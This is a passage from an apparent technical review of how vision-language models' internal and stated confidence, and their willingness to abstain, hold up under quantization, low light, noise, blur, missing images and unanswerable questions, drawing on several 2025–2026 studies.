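DarkEQA does not show whether the models' confidence fell along with their accuracy, because it reports only accuracy, with no token probabilities or stated confidence. It also instructs the models to pick exactly one answer, so here too they cannot abstain. If a confidence measure were added, the average confidence of the six open models on noisy frames would have to fall by about 13 points at level 3 and about 36 at level 5 to pass the level test.

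## The repeat with a larger model and compressed weights

Tests of two models with about two billion parameters each cannot show whether a larger model gives a better warning. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, dated one day after the original paper, Ferdous asks which option gives someone with a 16 GB graphics card the most useful confidence signal: a small model at full precision, the same model compressed, or a larger model compressed.

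The three models were Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters at full precision, the same model compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and the 7-billion-parameter version at 4 bits. The design was the same as the original, with 1,900 answers per model and 5,700 in all. This time the software saved the list of photographs and options on the first run and stopped any later run that did not reproduce it, so all three models got identical questions.

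| Average over the 19 conditions | 2B, full precision | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies with a readable confidence number | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, internal confidence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve, internal confidence | 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.008 |

Accuracy differs by less than five points, while internal AUROC ranges from 0.80 to 0.98. Ferdous therefore advises using memory for more parameters before using it for higher precision, and using internal confidence to decide when to defer, whatever the model's size.

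Stated confidence was still weak in the 7B model, even though that model gave a readable number every time. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.60 or lower in 8 of the 19 conditions, and only 0.51 to 0.56 in low light. ECE alone would make the full-precision 2B model's stated confidence (0.011) look better than its internal confidence (0.053).

### What four-bit storage does to an answer and its confidence

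Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. Full precision here is 16 bits per parameter, which allows about 65,000 different values, while 4 bits allow 16. This study uses a format called NF4, which groups parameters into small blocks. For each block, the software stores a scaling factor, divides the parameters by it, and replaces each result with the nearest of 16 fixed levels. The levels are closer together near zero, where most parameters are. The software converts the numbers back to 16 bits before each calculation, but the rounding errors remain. Two billion parameters take up about 4 GB at 16 bits and a little over 1 GB at 4 bits.

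The rounding errors slightly change the scores that the model computes for each token. Under greedy decoding, the answer changes only if a different token comes out on top. The confidence changes whenever the leading token's margin changes. With two candidate tokens and a lead of $m$ between their scores, the probability of the leading token is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Suppose the lead is 4 on a question the model gets right and 2 on one it gets wrong, so the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.88. If rounding lowers the first lead to 2.5 and raises the second to 3.5, the probabilities become 0.92 and 0.97. Both answers stay the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the wrong answer now has the higher confidence. Uneven errors like these lower AUROC. If rounding shrank every lead by the same factor, all the confidences would fall but their order would stay the same.

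This could explain why internal AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.80 in the 2B model while accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. The change in reply format may also have contributed. The compressed model often didn't follow the two-line format and replied with just the name of a dish, and for these replies the software averaged the token probabilities over the whole reply. A dish name that follows "Answer:" competes for probability mainly with other dishes, but in a bare reply its first token also competes with the word "Answer", which would have started the requested format.

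For example, a model certain of the dish might assign 0.55 to the first token of its name and 0.43 to "Answer". For a three-token name, internal confidence is then $(0.55 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.85$, lower than that of a wrong but formatted reply scored at 0.90. About a third of the compressed model's replies had no confidence number, and mixing these bare replies with formatted ones could lower AUROC even if the model's relative probabilities for the dishes were as informative as before. The paper does not report an AUROC for the formatted replies alone, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

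Compression to 4 bits did much less damage in a larger model of the same family. In *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs*, Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues (2026) compressed Qwen2-VL-7B and Idefics3-8B with two methods and tested them on VQAv2, a standard set of open questions about everyday photographs. They measured internal confidence as the product of the token probabilities. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the area under the risk-coverage curve rose from 0.038 to between 0.039 and 0.041 at 4 bits, depending on the method, whereas it nearly tripled in Ferdous's 2B model.

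Kurz and colleagues also measured the share of questions a system could answer while keeping its error rate at 1%. For Qwen2-VL-7B, that share fell from 42.6% to 41.1% at 4 bits with the better method, which uses sample data to decide how to round. With the simpler method, it fell to 39.5% at 4 bits and 21.2% at 3 bits. Idefics3-8B lost more with the simpler method, falling from 23.6% to 16.3% at 4 bits and 0.1% at 3 bits. The effect of 4-bit compression on confidence therefore varies with the model and method, and the large loss in the 2B model may reflect its size, the compression format, the bare replies or some mix of these.

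Rounding the weights can even improve calibration. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as CLIP, which match an image against candidate captions rather than generate text. Calibration improved in nearly 40% of 20,160 runs at 8 bits. It tended to improve in models trained on curated data and get worse in models trained on noisy web data. These models and bit widths are too different from Ferdous's to overturn the 2B result, but the findings undermine any general rule that compression makes confidence less reliable.

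### Does the gap widen with size?

Ferdous's central claim is that the gap between internal and stated confidence widens as the model grows. In the 4-bit models, the AUROC gap rises from 0.19 at 2B to 0.29 at 7B. However, the full-precision 2B model has a gap of $0.95 - 0.56 = 0.39$, larger than either.

Comparing models at the same precision is sensible, but the smaller model's internal signal was much weaker after compression. Part of the apparent benefit of size may therefore be that the 7B model tolerates compression better. Ferdous did not run a 7B model at full precision, so he could not separate the effect of size from that of compression tolerance. The stated-confidence figure for the compressed 2B model covers only the 64% of replies that contained a number.

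The data do support the narrower claim that, in a model with over three times as many parameters, stated confidence was still far worse than internal confidence on the same answers.

### The same model scored 22% and then 60%

The full-precision 2B model appears in both studies, and both papers describe the same test split, random seed, prompt, decoding method and darkening. In the darkest condition, the model got 22% right in the original run and 60% in the repeat. The second paper does not cite the original or comment on the difference.

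Chance in the selection of photographs is not a plausible explanation for the 38-point difference between the two runs. Even if the runs had used completely different photographs, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.4 points.

A difference in scoring is one possible cause. The repeat counts a bare reply such as "Beignets" as an answer, and Ferdous warns that scoring only an explicit answer field would understate the accuracy of models that ignore the format. The original paper describes taking the text after "Answer:" and gives no rule for replies without that line. If its software marked bare replies wrong, the 22% could be too low.

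Stricter scoring is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though. To do so, it would have had to reject 38 correct replies in the darkest condition alone. In the repeat, the full-precision model gave a readable confidence number in 99% of its 1,900 replies, so at most 28 replies lacked one, after allowing for rounding.

The calibration error in the original run points the same way. Suppose that 38 correct bare replies had counted as wrong. They would have had no confidence number, so the stated-confidence ECE would cover the other 62 replies, of which 22 were right. That is an accuracy of 35%, and with an average stated confidence of 0.87 the ECE would be about 0.52. Ferdous reported 0.650, which fits an accuracy of 22%. (This assumes that the software left replies without a number out of the calculation and did not fill in a default value.)

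More lenient scoring also doesn't easily explain the other 18 conditions, where the 2B model's average accuracy fell from 96% in the original run to 92% in the repeat (calculated from the published figures). Lenient scoring can only raise the accuracy of a given set of replies. The 7B model averaged 94% on those conditions in the repeat, below the 2B model's average from a day earlier. The photographs or the wrong options may therefore have differed between the runs despite the shared seed.

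Harder questions would have lowered the score in the darkest condition too, so something else must have made that condition easier. Weaker noise would have that effect, but neither paper gives the noise strength. If the repeat's software shrank the photographs before the model processed them, that could in principle explain both shifts, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes fine detail as well as noise. Neither paper mentions such a step, so this is speculation.

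Ferdous lists public repositories containing every prediction, vlm-reliability for the original run and vlm-scale-quant for the repeat. Comparing the two runs' replies in the darkest condition should show whether scoring caused the difference. The estimates above use only the figures printed in the papers, so the cause remains unverified.

The discrepancy weakens the original paper's most dramatic result. Qwen2-VL-2B evidently does not always collapse to blind guessing at this nominal darkness. It is unclear whether the collapse in ranking would recur, because the second paper does not report the full-precision model's internal AUROC for the darkest condition. The model's average of 0.95 would be compatible with another 0.62 in that condition if the other conditions averaged about 0.97.

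### One threshold for clean and dark photographs

The repeat adds the transfer test, which the original study lacked. The counts below, for 100 photographs per condition, follow from the rates Ferdous published for thresholds set so that the model answers 90% of the clean photographs.

| Model | Condition | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 4-bit | Clean | 90 | 88 | 2 |
| 2B, 4-bit | Glare, ×3.0 | 65 | 53 | 12 |
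| 2B, 4-bit | Low light, ×0.15 | 48 | 42 | 6 |
| 7B, 4-bit | Clean | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 7B, 4-bit | Glare, ×3.0 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| 7B, 4-bit | Low light, ×0.15 | 39 | 39 | 0 |

Both models' internal confidence clearly fell in the dark. The threshold was set so that 10% of clean photographs scored below it. In the darkest condition, 52% of photographs scored below it with the 2B model and 61% with the 7B model. When nearly all the scores on clean photographs are close to 1, even a small drop in the average can push many scores below a fixed threshold.

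The 2B model's response was too weak to be safe. The model would have got 41 of the dark photographs wrong, and the threshold caught 35 of those errors. The remaining 6 are 6% of all inputs but 12.5% of the answers a user would see, compared with about 2% on clean photographs. Glare was worse, with 12 wrong answers among 65. Of the conditions listed, this threshold let through the most errors under glare, which a check for darkness alone would have missed.

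The 7B model made no mistakes above the threshold. Zero errors in 39 answers does not imply an error rate of zero, however. The highest rate $p$ that would still produce such a clean run at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1 - p)^{39} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/39} \approx 0.074$$

so the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 7.4%. That would be acceptable if a wrong answer cost ten times as much as asking a person, but not if the system could tolerate only one error in a hundred answers. Showing that the error rate is below 1% would take 299 answers without a mistake, which at 39% coverage means about 770 dark photographs. The model admitted no errors in the other conditions either, but those reuse the same 100 photographs and most of them are much easier.

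Ferdous's conclusion that no configuration is safe in severe low light seems too pessimistic a reading of the transfer result. It rests on the 7B model's accuracy of 80% and its internal AUROC of 0.89, with an interval that reaches down to 0.80. The accuracy describes a system that answers every question, but the threshold makes the system defer some of them to a person. The AUROC covers the whole ranking, including the deferred photographs. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and 39 of the right ones ranked above every wrong one, an overall AUROC of 0.89 implies about 0.79 among the 61 deferred photographs, so the ranking is weaker where a person is already checking.

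The 7B result warrants caution because it comes from a single model on one kind of question and rests on only 39 answers. Deferral also created unnecessary work, since the model was right about 41 of the 61 photographs passed to a person. Accuracy differed greatly between two runs a day apart at the same nominal darkness, so a threshold that held in one may not hold in the other. Until someone explains this difference, the 7B result is encouraging evidence that deferral by internal confidence can work in severe low light, but the advice to check the image first still makes sense.

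### Internal confidence on other tasks

Ferdous's recommendation of internal confidence rests on one task, choosing among four dishes. On another task, the same kind of score was nearly useless in the same model. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and PaliGemma-3B on 1,000 yes/no questions from the POPE benchmark. The questions ask whether an object is in the picture and are designed to provoke false reports of absent objects.

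| AUROC on POPE | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Agreement among 10 sampled answers | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

The task probably matters a great deal, since PaliGemma's internal confidence had an AUROC of only 0.55 on POPE but 0.89 on VQAv2 and 0.86 on questions about text in images. Poor image quality cannot explain the low POPE score, because the photographs were undamaged. A plausible explanation is that questions designed to exploit a model's learned associations produce confident mistakes. A model that has learned that kitchens contain ovens may give "yes" a high probability when asked whether there is an oven in a kitchen without one.

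Each layer of the network turns its input into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer is right. Mann and colleagues recorded the hidden states for questions with known answers, trained a linear classifier on 60% of them, chose the best layer on another 20%, and tested on the rest. The same hidden states feed the model's output, so a high probe score suggests that the model contained information related to correctness that did not reach the probability of its answer.

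The figure of 0.97 for Qwen2-VL-7B is also uncertain because the sample is small. The model's accuracy on POPE was 87.4%, so a test set of 200 questions would contain only about 25 errors. The probe beat plain internal confidence in only 7 of 12 comparisons across models and benchmarks. Mann and colleagues did not test degraded images, and a probe trained on clean photographs has the same transfer problem as a threshold set on clean photographs.

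### A confidence of 0.999 on every question

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a later model from the same family, in the same 4-bit format. The model answered 55.6% of 2,000 open questions from VQAv2 correctly, but its internal confidence (the geometric mean of the token probabilities) averaged 0.999 and never fell below 0.9. Erol concludes that the confidence score is effectively constant and has no value for deciding when to defer.

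The ECE of 0.443 shows that the confidence scores were badly calibrated. But Erol reports no AUROC, and the scores could average 0.999 without all being identical. If right answers tended to get 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.998, a threshold set by coverage, as Ferdous set it, could still separate them.

The accuracy figure is also rough. The scoring software checks whether the reply contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains the reply. In one of the paper's examples, the model replied that nobody could definitively tell from the image alone whether a boat was seaworthy. The reference answer was "yes", so this reasonable abstention counted as an error.

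The near-constant score may be partly a measurement artefact. Erol suggests short answers could push token probabilities towards 1, but the model also averaged 0.998 when captioning 2,000 photographs, and captions are neither short nor predictable. For a 15-token caption, 0.998 per token means the model gave its exact wording a probability of about 0.97, although many other wordings would be just as good. The scores may be this high because the software read the probabilities after a decoding setting had sharpened them. The paper argues that any reasonable measure would show the same saturation, but does not test an alternative.

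Erol's other model, SmolVLM2-500M, had confidence scores that varied much more, and Erol says they separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent on VQAv2. The published counts for each confidence bin give an estimated AUROC of about 0.56, treating answers in the same bin as ties, which is only slightly better than the 0.5 a constant score would get. Accuracy rose only from 46% to 50% between confidences of 0.4 and 0.9, and it reached 72% above 0.9.

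Together with the POPE results, this rules out a general recommendation to trust token probabilities. Ferdous found that token probabilities beat stated confidence for two sizes of Qwen2-VL on multiple-choice questions about food. An engineer would have to measure AUROC again before relying on token probabilities for a new task.

### A trained estimator under shift

Kurz and colleagues also tested a remedy that combines token probabilities with hidden states. They left the vision-language model unchanged and trained a small neural network, the Selector, to predict whether an answer is right. The Selector's inputs are summaries of the image and the question, the hidden state that produces the first answer token, and the probability of the whole answer.

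The Selector helped on ordinary VQAv2 questions, especially for the weaker model. At an error rate of 1%, full-precision Idefics3-8B could answer 36.3% of the questions with the Selector, up from 23.6% with token probabilities alone. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the share rose from 42.6% to 46.4%. With the better compression method, both 4-bit models with the Selector could answer more questions than the full-precision models without it.

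Kurz and colleagues then tested the VQAv2-trained Selector, without retraining it, on less familiar inputs. They first mixed in growing shares of AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to fool such models, and finally switched to VizWiz, in which blind people photographed their surroundings and asked about them. VizWiz combines conversational questions with lower-quality images, so of the three datasets it most resembles a bad photograph from a real user. Accuracy and coverage fell as the inputs shifted, at every level of compression. The Selector kept coverage higher than token probabilities alone did, but under the most severe shift it only delayed the collapse. Its scores also stayed closely correlated with the models' own token probabilities, so if a photograph leaves those probabilities too high, the Selector's score will probably be too high as well.

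## Large commercial models on corrupted, missing and unreadable images

Companies that sell access to their largest models often withhold token probabilities, but users can still ask a model for its confidence and see whether it declines to answer. A refusal is also an uncertainty signal, and researchers can test it in the same ways as a confidence score. For example, a reply that the photograph is too dark to tell would provide the warning that the small models failed to give. Neither Ferdous nor Park and colleagues could measure refusals, because their prompts or scoring required a choice among listed answers.

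### Three early models under graded damage

*Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images with Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression, each at five severities. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current products. The study is still useful because it increases the damage step by step and records refusals separately from answers.

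It has 36 easy questions about everyday photographs ("What color is the plane?"), 29 hard ones about scenes in Japan, written to test whether models can identify their own limits, and 13 counting questions. Each question comes in 16 versions, including one with the undamaged original, which makes 3,744 queries across the three models. The researchers prompted the models for a confidence between 0 and 100% on the easy and hard questions, and for a 95% confidence interval on the counting questions. They graded every answer by hand, which kept the question sets small.

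On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the damage increased, while stated confidence stayed fairly stable. Average confidence was above accuracy for every model, kind of damage and severity. ECE rose with severity in all nine combinations of model and damage, most steeply for Claude and Gemini under noise and only slightly under blur and compression.

The models made more errors on the hard questions, and the same pattern was clearer, with ECE rising roughly linearly in all nine combinations. GPT-4V had the lowest ECE on both sets. Most stated confidences were between 80 and 100%, even though this prompt, unlike Ferdous's, contained no sample number that could have raised them.

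Stated confidence did sometimes fall. Claude correctly located a photographed bridge in Kyoto, but under heavy blur it named Lake Como in Italy. Its confidence ranged from 90% down to 60% over the six versions of the image, which was not a large enough drop. In another case, GPT-4V's confidence stayed at 95% even though its answer changed. It first said that a sheep had a tag on its ear, but at the second noise level it said that there was nothing unusual on the sheep.

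The counting results were worse. The models' 95% ranges contained the true number less than 25% of the time in most conditions, including on undamaged photographs. Their best guesses were often close, but the ranges around them were far too narrow. Extra damage to the images had no consistent effect, since the ranges already usually missed the true number.

Each point on these curves covers at most 36 answers. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the change between two neighbouring severities means little. The agreement across nine combinations is better evidence, although all nine reuse the same questions.

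### Why refusals complicate the measurement

Borszukovszki and colleagues counted a refusal as neither right nor wrong and recorded no confidence for it. This is reasonable, but it lets ECE improve without any change in the confidence numbers. Suppose a model answers 36 questions about badly damaged photographs, gets 18 right, and gives 85% confidence every time. Its ECE is $0.85 - 0.50 = 0.35$. If it instead refuses 12 of the questions it would have got wrong and still gives 85% confidence on the other 24, it gets 18 of those 24 right, and its ECE falls to $0.85 - 0.75 = 0.10$.

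This may account for part of GPT-4V's advantage. It refused much more often than the other two models on blurred easy photographs and on the hard questions. But on noisy easy photographs, all three refused about equally often and GPT-4V still had the lowest ECE, so refusals cannot explain the whole advantage.

The opposite mistake, refusing a question the model could have answered, would not worsen its accuracy or ECE, though in a deployed system a person would have to do the work. Some refusals had other causes. Gemini's safety settings blocked eight easy or hard queries, probably because the software misclassified distorted images as explicit content.

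The models were more likely to recognize heavy blur and decline to answer than they were with noise. Noise sometimes led them to give unrelated answers, and some replies described a noisy photograph as a pointillist painting. The models rarely declined the counting questions. Out of 208 queries each, GPT-4V refused 9, Gemini refused 2 and Claude refused none. One of the 13 counting questions is unanswerable because it asks for the number of bamboo trees in a picture that doesn't show the trunks. Each model was asked this question 16 times, so even if all 9 of GPT-4V's refusals were on this question, it still gave a number the other 7 times.

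### Permission to abstain

A later paper, *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), evaluates stated confidence in newer models and on more kinds of task. It covers three categories of vision-language model, four task domains and three scenarios. Its prompts include a finished example with a confidence of 80%, which raises the same concern as the sample value of 85 in Ferdous's prompt.

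Models' confidence can also be insensitive to problems other than corrupted images. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) compared eight uncertainty estimates in 12 vision-language models on clinical image questions. The estimates were least useful where the models were least accurate. When the researchers hid the correct multiple-choice option, accuracy fell sharply but uncertainty barely changed.

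In *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2026) tested whether models could spot anomalous images and handle images that fit several categories. Newer and larger models did better than earlier ones, but they tended to follow instructions strictly, so when the prompt asked for a category, they often named one confidently even if the image was unclear or did not belong to any.

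On natural photographs, such as those in ImageNet, prompting the models to abstain from uncertain predictions largely fixed this, giving near-perfect robustness in several settings. The same approach did not work for classifying galaxies by shape, which Wang and Nalisnick attribute to a lack of specialized knowledge. A model that lacks information about which features distinguish two kinds of galaxy cannot easily determine whether a picture shows enough of them. They also propose using the diversity of a model's captions for an image to predict when the model will abstain successfully, which requires no labelled answers.

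### How often newer models decline

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) introduce MM-AQA, a benchmark that measures abstention on questions with no supportable answer. They took answerable questions and altered the image, the document or the wording until the evidence no longer settled the answer. About 45% of the benchmark's 2,079 items are unanswerable. 553 items come from MMMU, a set of university-level questions with diagrams and other images, and the other 1,526 concern long documents.

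The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight Qwen 2.5-32B-VL under two main prompts. The plain prompt allowed the models to abstain but didn't draw attention to that option. The other stressed the consequences of a wrong answer. The table gives results for the MMMU part. The share of answerable questions that the models declined to answer is an approximate figure, calculated here from the published rates.

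| Model | Prompt | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Plain | 60.7% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cost of error | 59.7% | 5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5 | Plain | 68.3% | 1% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | Cost of error | 61.8% | 11% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | Plain | 50.0% | 1% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | Cost of error | 47.3% | 2% | 18.2% |

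Under the plain prompt, all three models answered at least 95% of the questions that had no supportable answer. The cost-of-error prompt raised refusals much more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Claude, for example, declined about nine times as large a share of the unanswerable questions. The images and questions were the same under both prompts, which suggests that the models could detect some of the problems but did not mention them until the prompt emphasized the consequences of errors.

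A refusal is a score with two levels, so its AUROC for telling unanswerable from answerable questions follows directly from the table. If $u$ is the share of unanswerable questions declined and $f$ the share of answerable ones declined,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + u - f}{2}$$

This gives about 0.69 for Claude, 0.63 for GPT-5 and 0.58 for Qwen under the cost-of-error prompt, and below 0.52 for all three under the plain prompt. Even under the cost-of-error prompt, the models answer most of the unanswerable questions.

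Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models need training in abstention and that better prompts will not be enough, but one of their results makes this less certain. When they told Claude to work out which evidence was present and which was missing before deciding whether to answer, it declined 62.8% of the unanswerable questions on the MMMU part and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right. Both figures are better than with either prompt in the table. The same instruction worked less well on documents, where Claude declined 82.8% of the unanswerable questions but got only 46.4% of the answerable ones right, compared with 67.3% under the plain prompt.

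When a second instance of Claude checked the first one's answer, the two-instance setup declined 82.9% of the unanswerable questions in the MMMU part, even under the plain prompt, but it also declined about half of the answerable ones.

The best confidence threshold for one part of the benchmark did not transfer to the other. Claude rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and software treated low ratings as refusals. On documents, rejecting every answer rated 4 or lower worked best. It caught 76.6% of the unanswerable questions and left accuracy at 60.0%. On the MMMU part, the best rule was to reject only answers rated 1, which caught 14 of the 253 unanswerable questions. The document threshold would have caught 58.9% of them, but it would also have rejected so many correct answers that the overall score would have fallen. The researchers chose both thresholds on the test questions, so these results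 are optimistic.

### Visible gaps and damaged evidence

Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 26 of 60 questions (43.3%, 95% interval about 31% to 56%) about images with blur, extreme underexposure or black bars across them. It was given the cost-of-error prompt with step-by-step reasoning, and the rate under the plain prompt was probably far lower. The paper reports only a pooled rate and does not separate the dark images from the others.

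Madhusudhan and colleagues argue that models decline to answer when evidence is clearly missing but try to work out an answer when it is degraded or contradictory. The table shows Claude's refusal rate for each kind of alteration, using the same prompt.

| Part | Alteration | Items | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Question asks for something the image cannot supply | 65 | 78.5% |
| MMMU | Question has several defensible answers or contradicts itself | 48 | 45.8% |
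| MMMU | Blur, darkness or black bars | 60 | 43.3% |
| MMMU | Large crop, masks or overlay | 80 | 26.2% |
| Documents | Evidence masked, blurred or hidden | 354 | 86.4% |
| Documents | Numbers or table columns corrupted | 196 | 71.4% |
| Documents | Period outside the document, or false table rows | 54 | 64.8% |
| Documents | Contradictory note added | 85 | 37.6% |

The explanation is that a hidden page leaves an obvious gap, which the model can detect before it attempts an answer. A partly masked diagram still has visible fragments, and the question beside it reads normally, so the model starts to infer the missing parts. When a note contradicts other evidence, the model tends to reconcile the two instead of reporting the conflict.

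The results fit a distinction between obvious and less obvious gaps better than one between absent and degraded evidence. The group with the lowest refusal rate included a mask that covered at least 70% of the image and an alteration that cut off half the picture. Blurred figures count as removed evidence in the document part but as obscured evidence in the MMMU part. When Claude's confidence ratings were used to decide whether to abstain, blurred document figures were the easiest category to catch, at 96.4%, so blur can evidently be an obvious warning. The researchers proposed their explanation after seeing the results, so it would need a new test.

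If it holds, models should refuse to answer more readily when a photograph is completely black than when it shows a faint, suggestive outline, and the risk would be greatest for photographs that are dark but not completely black. MM-AQA does not vary the severity of the corruption, so it cannot test this.

It is also doubtful that its dark images are unanswerable. The software divides every pixel value by 15, which the paper equates with 3.9 stops of underexposure and calls visually irrecoverable. That conversion assumes that pixel values are proportional to light. For ordinary stored pixels, the brightness curve used by Park and colleagues gives $2.2 \times \log_2 15 \approx 8.6$ stops, slightly less dark than their most severe level. When they darkened images to that most severe level without adding noise, brightening the images restored most of the accuracy that their six open models had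 lost.

Dividing brightness by 15 leaves values from 0 to 17. In a diagram, black lines would stay at 0 and a white background would drop to 17, so simple brightening could probably make the lines readable. Human reviewers confirmed 98% of a sample of the unanswerable items, but a person looking at an unbrightened image might miss detail that the file still contains. MM-AQA counts any answer to such a question as an error, even if the model found the evidence.

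The screening of the altered questions could also make the refusal rates too high. Two vision-language models screened each question. The process automatically kept questions that both models judged unanswerable, sent disagreements to people for review, and dropped questions that both models confidently answered. Some of the dropped questions were still answerable, but others may have been the unanswerable ones that most reliably fool models.

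### Answers without an image

The simplest test of missing evidence is to remove the image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) did this with 4,751 image questions in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They tested three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) and two open-weight models (Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama-4-Scout). At least one of the five models answered correctly on 46.1% of the questions.

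Five models have five chances to guess, so that result may not show that many questions give away their answers. On a yes/no question, the chance that at least one of five random guesses is right is $1 - (1/2)^5 = 0.969$. The paper gives the corresponding baseline for each type of question that has one.

| Type of question | Questions | At least one model right | Expected from five random guesses |
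|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 2,280 | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Yes/no | 536 | 86.2% | 96.9% |
| Other open questions | 1,935 | 17.5% | No fixed chance level |

The models did worse than guessing on the first two types, partly because they sometimes declined or returned nothing. Only the results on the open questions clearly show that some answers can be predicted from the text. GPT-5.5's results are especially hard to use because, under a limit of 128 output tokens, it returned an empty reply to 78.9% of the questions without an image and 38.4% of those with one. Ahmed and colleagues rightly do not count an empty reply as abstention.

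The five models mentioned the missing picture far more often for some subjects than for others. On average, they declined 43% of questions about scanned documents and 49% of questions about text in photographs, but only 3% of questions from a medical exam set and almost none about microscopy. The question format may explain most of the difference, since the document questions are open-ended and the medical ones are multiple choice. A question about the date on a letter obviously needs the letter, whereas a medical question with written options looks much like an ordinary exam question.

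Answering without the image is sometimes reasonable. On the medical exam questions, the picture raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point (the rounded figures are 41% and 43%). An ideal reasoner could answer many of these questions from the text, while expressing suitably low confidence and noting that the picture was missing. Ahmed and colleagues did not collect confidence scores in this test, so the results do not show whether the models were suitably unsure.

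GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the newest commercial models in the studies discussed here, and their developers have since released later ones. The tests with black images used only open models. Ahmed and colleagues gave ten of them a black image, a wrong image from the same field, or a wrong image from another field. They call a reply a "mirage" if it treats such an image as if it supported the question. Across the three kinds of invalid image, mirage rates ranged from 45.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 88.2% for Idefics3-8B.

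Even Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best of them, produced a mirage for 73.9% of black images, compared with 37.5% of wrong images from the same field and 23.7% of those from another field. Human reviewers found that the automatic judge overestimated mirages overall but agreed well with their own judgments on black images. On a separate set of questions, instructing the model to answer directly raised its overall mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. Studies that require a direct answer may therefore suppress many of the warnings a model would otherwise give.

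### Why training tolerates a missing image

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the training objective. Let $A$ be the answer, $Q$ the question and $V$ the image. Training penalizes a model for giving low probability to the right answer. For the best possible model that uses the image, the average penalty is the entropy $H(A \mid Q, V)$. For the best model that ignores the image, it is $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is

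$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

which is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the wording of the questions nearly gives away the answers, the difference is small, and a model that ignores images does almost as well in training as one that looks at them. The training data also contain no black images paired with questions, so nothing in the objective determines what the model does with one.

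To describe what happens then, the paper supposes that the model fills in the missing image from the question:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q)\, dv \approx p(a \mid q, v^\star)$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the missing image, $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is the probability of image $v$ given question $q$ under the training data, and $v^\star$ is the most likely image. The two sides of the approximation can differ greatly in confidence. Suppose a question asks for the colour of a car, and the cars in matching training photographs are 40% white, 30% black and 30% red. Averaging over possible images gives white a probability of 40%, which is what the ideal reasoner would report. A model that relies on a single imagined photograph of a white car gives white nearly 100%.

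The approximation is accurate only when one kind of image is much more likely than the others or when all the likely images lead to the same answer. The theory therefore explains why training does not stop a model from answering when it cannot see the image, but explaining overconfidence requires an additional assumption about how the model fills in the missing information.

The training experiments support the first part. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on valid images raised its overall mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding black images with a refusal as the target reply eliminated mirages on black images but left the rate on wrong images at 91.6%. Adding both kinds of wrong image instead lowered all the rates, but the rate on black images was still 21.8%. Training on black and wrong images together eliminated mirages on black images and lowered the overall rate to 6.1%. The full method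 reduced mirages on black images from 73.9% to 0.4% on average over four training runs, but refusals on valid images rose from 2.6% to 14.8%.

A version trained to decline black and wrong images also declined more often as the researchers blurred valid ones, although the invalid images in its training did not include blurred ones. Its refusal rate rose from 22.2% to 74.8%. The rate was already high on clear images, however, and the increase alone does not establish that the model refused the questions it would have got wrong.

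### Refusals change with the wording

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether moving an instruction from before the question to after it affects refusals in three small open models. The move would make no difference if refusals depended only on the evidence. The test used 900 questions that the images could not answer. One instruction asked the model to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence.

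| Model | Refused, no instruction | Refused, instruction before question | Refused, instruction after question | Questions that switched with position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.9% | 33.3% | 17.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 65.4% | 57.3% | 13.7% |
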